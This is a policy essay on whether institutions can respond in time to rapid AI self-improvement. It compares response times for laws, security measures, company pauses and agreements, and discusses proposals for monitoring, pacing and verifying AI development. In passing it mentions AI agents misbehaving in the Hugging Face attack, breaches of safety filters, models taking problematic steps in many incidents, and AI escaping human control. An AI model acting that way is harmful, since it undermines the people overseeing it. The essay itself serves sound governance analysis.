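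The estimate is a rough judgement, and nobody has yet tested it by building such a system. A government that treated the problem as an emergency might do better, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme based on that idea. AI could also help, since OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws within days, but it would help less with constructing secure buildings or replacing hardware. A company can improve its security a good deal without reaching the top level, and Anthropic presumably expects to do so during its six-week delay.

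### The response times together

The table gives the length of each stage in months. Totals exclude stages marked with a dash. For the two voluntary agreements, the count starts when Hugging Face disclosed the attack and ends at the announcement or signature.

| Measure | Noticing | Deciding | Putting into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | 14 | 37 | 42 to 50 | 93 to 101 |
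| Top-level security for model weights (estimate) | — | — | 60 | 60 |
| EU fines for developers of general-purpose models | 7 | 11 | 26 | 44 |
| California's SB 53, counting the vetoed bill | — | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| New York's RAISE Act | — | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Illinois audits | — | — | at least 17 | at least 17 |
| EU ban on sexual images made without consent | — | up to 8 | 4 | up to 12 |
| Anthropic's discovery of the gap in its filters | 11 | — | — | 11 |
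| Anthropic's pauses after the breaches | up to 4 | up to 1 | 0 | up to 5 |
| White House accord | — | 2.5 | — | 2.5 |
| US–China channel | — | 2.3 | — | 2.3 |
| OpenAI's pause after the July incident | 0.3 | up to 1 | 0 | up to 1.3 |
| OpenAI's pause and repairs in September | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the *AI 2027* scenario, nine months pass between AI taking over programming and AI surpassing people at almost all mental work. Of the measures in the table, only the pauses, the repairs and the voluntary agreements clearly fit into nine months from start to finish. The California law and the EU ban would also fit if lawmakers had passed them before the nine months began. Even 11 days of repairs could be slow in Davidson and Houlden's central case, which is more extreme, because AI software would double in efficiency in about that time.

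An average of these figures would mean very little. One company can decide on a pause, whereas the AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of the EU's 27 governments. Lawmakers also delay the start of a law to give companies time to comply, so the 12 months in New York don't show how fast the state could act if it had to. The table includes only cases that became public, so it leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed yet, which makes noticing look quicker than it is.

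None of these responses took place during a takeoff either. Frightened governments might drop their usual procedures and act in days, or several crises might arrive at once and the same 36 people might have to deal with all of them. We can't tell which is more likely from a dozen or so cases in calmer years, and those cases are little evidence of whether the measures worked once they were in force.

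### A warning sign that was hard to recognise

Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its main test is a doubling in the pace of progress. It must also be plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the increase, and it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic planned to have better protection against theft and to be monitoring all its AI development by the time it reached the threshold.

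In its review of the company's August risk report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. His article also traces how Anthropic's own position changed:

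- **15 July:** the models that the risk report covers exist by this date.
- **14 August:** Anthropic publishes the report and puts the acceleration below a factor of 2.
- **26 October:** its prospectus warns that it may not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- **2 November:** an amended version says that this has already happened in the past, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
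- **5 November:** METR publishes its review.
- **10 November:** Anthropic says that it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models.

If the mid-July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to say so. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training two more models in that time. If they hadn't, the delay was shorter, but nobody can say by how much, because experts who have seen the private data still disagree about when a model crossed the threshold.

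Part of the problem is a lack of good evidence. Benchmark scores measure how good a model is after people have done the research that produced it. Tests of what AI can do unaided have become too easy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for its February report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

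The reporting schedule adds to the delay. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report came out a month after its cut-off date, and METR's review followed almost three months later. On that schedule, if a model crossed a threshold the day after one report's cut-off date, the public would get an outside review seven to ten months later, unless Anthropic announced this sooner or described it in the documents that accompany new models.

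Anthropic announced it sooner this time because its policy applies when the company *expects* a doubling as well as when it observes one. The day before the announcement, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold, so a rule that required measured results might not have been triggered yet. But outsiders have to take the forecast on trust. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts.

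If a measure takes a year to put into force and the signal for it is confirmed four months late, protection begins 16 months after the event it was supposed to follow. Anthropic's own security work may be a smaller example. By 26 October, before the formal warning from METR's review or its own finding, the company had already decided to delay its next training run to make security improvements. But when it announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, those improvements were not due to be finished until January. Some of them may go beyond what the policy requires, but any that it does require were late by Anthropic's own plan, even though the company had set the threshold itself and had better data on it than anyone else.

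## What would have to be done in advance, and what could wait

Slow institutions and fast self-improvement don't always add up to a shortage of time, since a fast takeoff in 2045 would still leave almost two decades for work that can begin now. To get from "self-improvement would be fast" to "there is little time to prepare", someone has to show four more things about any given protective measure:

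1. Self-improvement starts soon, or starts without anyone noticing.
2. The measure takes longer than the warning people get.
3. Nobody can hurry the measure enough to close the gap.
4. Nobody can slow AI progress enough to close it.

Modest efforts to speed up a measure and to slow AI can be enough together when neither is enough alone. Suppose a measure takes 24 months to prepare and the warning leaves nine months. Cutting the preparation time to 12 months would still make the measure three months late. Slowing AI to three-quarters of its pace would stretch the nine months to 12, but the measure would still need 24. Doing both would get the measure ready just in time.

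### The warning from 22 researchers

The most prominent case for acting now is the paper Chan and colleagues published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

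The paper warns that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close", because AI progress would outpace normal policymaking. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and the researchers think full automation of AI research within the next few years is a serious possibility. Several of their proposals are ways to slow AI down.

They expect little warning partly because AI that can do research is easy to copy. They estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about half a million on a task that takes a human researcher a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. A company that employs thousands of researchers could therefore have millions soon after AI matched the best of them, provided the new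 AI needed no more computing power to run than today's. The number of chips available for experiments would not grow in the same way.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly research might accelerate once AI did all of it. They use estimates for three fields of AI research to set λ, the benefit of extra researchers, at 1.40, and β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, at 1.01. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so a year's progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

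Most of that acceleration comes late. The pace triples in roughly the first year, then more than triples again in the next five months. A government that waited for AI to take over the research would have time for something like the EU's ban on sexual images made without consent, which took up to 12 months, but not for a law like California's SB 53, which took 23 months.

The 17-month estimate depends on a doubtful value for λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though the paper lists duplicated work among the things that hold research back. If λ were 0.6 and the returns to research effort stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take about three years. The calculation also leaves out shortages of compute and data. In two of the three fields, the plausible range for the returns includes values below 1, at which progress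 would slow down.

The paper also treats the consequences as uncertain. AI might far surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it did so in general, which would give society more time. Even if AI were superhuman at everything, physical experiments, supply chains and regulation could delay new technology. The paper argues that the stakes justify urgent preparation despite these doubts, and it proposes three kinds of preparation.

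The first task is to find out what is happening inside the companies. Governments could require standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast models improve, and how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. They could also place auditors inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors. They would need enough staff to read the reports. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. If the companies sent reports on 20,000 of these incidents to the EU's 36-person evaluation unit, each member would have more than 500 to read.

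The paper also proposes ways to steer and constrain the process. Governments could allow further development only if monitoring is adequate, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or arrange with data centres to pause particular research. They could also require companies to test automated researchers on isolated networks. The paper warns that governments might abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favourite.

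Finally, it recommends that governments prepare for the effects by writing emergency plans, building defences against engineered diseases, learning to use AI safely in their own work, and making sure officials use AI lawfully.

### Preparing a measure before switching it on

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. This could greatly shorten response times. SB 53 took 23 months, and only the last three were spent bringing it into force. If legislators had already passed such a law and set it to take effect when a particular warning sign appeared, nine months' warning would be plenty.

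*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a similar case for "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. People who disagree about the danger could still agree on this, because having the ability doesn't commit anyone to using it.

A conditional law needs a sign that people can recognise. In Forethought's paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest agreeing on one beforehand, such as the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, if AI improved through a series of modest advances, people might never all agree that something serious was happening. By Amdahl's law, automating half the work would by itself at most double the speed of research, so this sign might well appear while there was still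 time to act.

But experts could argue for months over whether the share was 45 or 55 per cent, much as they did over Anthropic's threshold. Legislators could guard against this by adding a fixed date by which the law would take effect even if experts still disagreed.

### What later AI could do instead

Some problems may not need human preparation at all. Working on a problem now achieves little if it can wait and AI will soon be far better than people at solving it. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's test, people can leave a problem for later if AI will be able to help before the problem arises and before the chance to deal with it disappears.

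Their example of work that could wait is searching for new drugs by hand. If AI dramatically speeds up drug discovery soon, it will find far more than people could by searching harder today, so the extra effort would help only patients who need treatment before then. This argument depends on the AI arriving soon. If it took 15 years, those patients would include nearly everyone who is seriously ill today.

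Their example of something that can't wait is an agreement between the United States and China to share power after superintelligence arrives. While neither side knows who will get there first, both may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share, and no later AI can bring the uncertainty back.

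The agreement is therefore urgent, but it might not hold, because a winner with superintelligence could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible is very hard, but they think AI could help with that too. If so, the two countries would need help from fairly advanced AI while neither was clearly ahead, and that period could be short.

### Whether AI would hurry the preparations

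People who expect AI to transform research should also expect it to help people prepare. AI can draft laws, look for loopholes, test defences and run safety experiments. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI helped people find common ground in political discussions, so even negotiation might go faster.

How much AI could speed up preparation depends on which steps take the time. Suppose an inspection agency takes 36 months to set up, with 12 spent on analysis and drafting and 24 on elections, consultation, hiring and training. If AI did the analysis and drafting instantly, the agency would still need 24 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly note that politicians serve fixed terms of several years and that replacing a company's chief executive can take months or longer, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins will probably still be in charge when it ends.

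Officials also need permission to use the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. If a government took a year to approve each new model and companies released one every three months, its staff would always be about four models behind. Governments can start changing their purchasing rules and training staff now, which would make every later task quicker.

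Another problem with relying on AI for safety work is that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI, according to Chan and colleagues. If people had to check all of the AI's safety research, the checking would become the slowest step.

### Plans that fit the wrong technology

Early plans can also fail to anticipate important developments, as the EU's did when it proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Even someone who tried hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the resulting problems. They also see limited value in preparing now for technologies that would probably come late in the process, such as nanotechnology.

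*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes several possible courses for AI so that policymakers can test their plans against each, instead of planning for only one. Even these scenarios needed renewing quickly. The office developed its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and followed it with the new one in June 2026.

A plan that probably won't fit the circumstances can still be worth making. If it has a one-in-five chance of fitting, its benefit when it does fit must be more than five times its cost. This favours cheap plans, and measures that work with many kinds of AI. Officials who take part in an emergency exercise learn whom to call, whichever model causes the emergency. A law that regulates one way of building AI could stop protecting anyone within a year, and companies might go on obeying it long afterwards.

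### The time before a dangerous ability spreads

There can also be time to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, considers abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or hack a power grid. The first model with such an ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, and often within a couple of years a good laptop can do the same. Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", which begins when people can clearly see that an ability is coming and ends when anyone can get it.

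Her examples of what to do in that time include helping the operators of important infrastructure redesign their computer security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to detect outbreaks. She isn't an expert in computer security or biosecurity and offers these as illustrations. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends adaptation for a related reason. It argues that restricting AI gets harder as more developers can build it, and that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones.

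The buffer may be shorter than a couple of years. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models lag the best closed ones by four months. Running one of those models may still take expensive equipment, so the buffer could be four months against a well-funded group and longer against someone with a laptop.

An intelligence explosion inside one company could lengthen the buffer. Suppose the company is four months ahead, then makes a year's progress in two months while everyone else continues at the old pace. The others would then need 14 months to catch up with its newest model. During that time, the company could use the model to strengthen other people's defences. This works only if the company tells those people what is coming and nobody steals the model, which is one reason the slow work of securing model weights matters.

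Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if AI progressed so fast that several new threats arrived at once. Adaptation buffers also offer little protection against AI that escapes human control, because that danger comes from the newest model itself, before its capabilities have spread. They are therefore a good answer to the claim that there is no time to prepare for misuse, but not to the same claim about losing control.

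### Smith's objection to the debate

The economist Noah Smith argues that if some level of AI sets off an intelligence explosion, slower progress would only postpone it. Halving the pace might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could organise one. He also doesn't expect alignment research to keep up once the explosion starts.

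Those extra years are worth more than Smith allows. Two years would have been enough to take California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act from start to finish. Five would be enough, by RAND's rough estimate, to reach the highest level of security for model weights. Even a delay that doesn't prevent an event can give people enough time to prepare for it. Smith is right that the years are wasted if nobody uses them, and that they don't guarantee a solution to alignment.

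He also argues that AI progress is already fast enough to be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an explosion. If progress continues at its present steady pace, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields before long.

This is a good reason not to make every preparation depend on proof that an explosion is coming. A city that improves its hospitals and computer networks benefits whether or not one comes. But Smith goes too far in treating the two cases as nearly the same. As Bostrom pointed out, people can replace failed measures only if the takeoff is slow. With only ten months, a government would have to get a new agency right on the first attempt.

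### Slowing AI to gain time

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must lengthen the window by improving their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his two reasons: AI's growing ability to build better AI could take progress beyond human understanding, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how badly AI agents could misbehave. He wants companies to spend the time on more careful operations, alignment, testing, and research into what happens inside models.

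Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. As Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* explains, he wants a pace that others can verify rather than a complete stop, so that the pace doesn't depend on each company's restraint.

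The leaders of rival companies quickly agreed, but they may not all mean the same thing. Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new abilities from public release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release would lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer, but it would not slow self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research.

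By the end of November, Amodei had turned his plan into principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general.

A speed limit would have to be strict to gain much time. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software becomes about 370 times as efficient by the time progress is ten times as fast. The table shows how long it would take to reach that efficiency under different limits, with everything else unchanged.

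| Fastest pace allowed | Time to reach the same efficiency |
|---|---|
| No limit | 17 months |
| 3 times the starting pace | 19 months |
| Twice the starting pace | 23 months |
| The starting pace | 38 months |
| Half the starting pace | 77 months |

Limiting progress to three times its starting pace gains only two months, because progress doesn't reach that speed until most of the 17 months have passed. Holding progress at the starting pace gains 21 months. Regulators would also have to measure the pace, and METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows how hard that is. Limits on what inspectors can count, such as the computing power a company gives to automated research, would be easier to enforce.

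MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting earlier could lower the peak speed of AI progress. If researchers found more of the possible software improvements now, fewer would remain for AI to find quickly later. This would give people longer to work with advanced AI before the fastest period, but it would also make that AI arrive sooner, leaving less time for treaties and security programmes that take years.

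Delay has drawbacks too. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If slower AI progress meant slower medical progress, some people would die who might have lived. Governments could reduce this harm by limiting automated AI research while leaving hospitals and laboratories free to use existing models, though patients would still wait longer for any treatments that better models might make possible.

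The people who build AI also have some influence over its pace. Mowshowitz directs his readers to an open letter on the subject by employees of the leading companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse earlier suggested that machine-learning researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed certain lines. They advised doing this soon, because researchers will lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs.

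### Rivals, verification and who decides

A company that slows down alone gains little time for the world. Suppose it leads its nearest rival by three months. If it stops completely, the rival catches up after three months. If it works at half speed, the rival catches up after six months, by which time the leader has made three months' progress instead of six. In both cases, the most advanced AI in the world arrives three months later. A longer delay would require the rival's agreement or a law that covers both companies.

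An agreement between countries to slow AI development looked unlikely when Amodei published his essay. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Alberto, who wrote the piece, concluded that there would be no agreement. Later in September the two governments did agree to a channel for AI incidents. This falls far short of a shared limit on the pace of AI development, but it gives them somewhere to discuss one.

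Governments would also have to check on each other. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspection agency and even military confrontation. These controls worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make.

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI. Toner notes that training a leading model may take hundreds of thousands of them, which are hard to hide. But a software explosion could run on chips a company already owns, and counting chips doesn't show whether they are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Inspectors would need evaluators on site, or chips that can report on their own use without revealing secrets. Toner thinks such chips could be promising for an agreement between the United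 States and China, but says they need much more technical work.

A measure for gaining time can itself take years to prepare. If governments don't develop ways to verify a slowdown until they want one, they may not trust each other enough to begin. The result could be worse than a failed agreement. Chan and colleagues warn that a country that feared a rival's intelligence explosion might threaten or launch a preemptive attack.

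Even within one country, people disagree about who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained commercial race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race, was preparing to go public and boasted of a $30 trillion market. A general slowdown might benefit a company that is already ahead.

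Karpf's objection is about who should set the limits, not whether limits are a good idea. Governments also have conflicts of interest, as the warning about favoured companies shows. Legislators could address much of both concerns by writing a rule before anyone knows which company it will hurt and having outside evaluators apply it to every company.

### Measures for windows of different lengths

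The table groups measures by how long a window they suit. Those for a window of unknown length are useful whether it turns out to be short or long, and several of them speed up the other measures.

| Length of window | Measure | Why it suits that window |
|---|---|---|
| Months | Repair security flaws and pause particular research runs | One company can decide and act within weeks |
| Months | Carry out an emergency plan that officials have already written and rehearsed | The slow work is over before the emergency begins |
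| Months | Give people who defend important networks early access to new models | Defensive software spreads quickly, though some organisations are slow to install it |
| Years | Set up an inspection agency with trained staff | Hiring and training take time even when AI helps |
| Years | Protect model weights against the most capable state hackers | RAND's rough estimate is five years of research and development |
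| Years | Build disease monitoring, vaccine production and stockpiles | People have to build, make and distribute physical things |
| Years | Develop ways to verify an international limit on AI research | The technology isn't ready, and rival governments have to trust it |
| Unknown | Require regular reports on how much AI speeds up AI research | They help governments estimate how long the window is |
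| Unknown | Pass laws that start at an agreed warning sign, or on a fixed date if nobody can agree that it has appeared | Most of the delay is over before the sign appears |
| Unknown | Agree to share power and benefits | Each side has a reason to agree only while it might lose |
| Unknown | Let officials use advanced AI safely, and train them to do so | It speeds up later decisions, whatever they are about |
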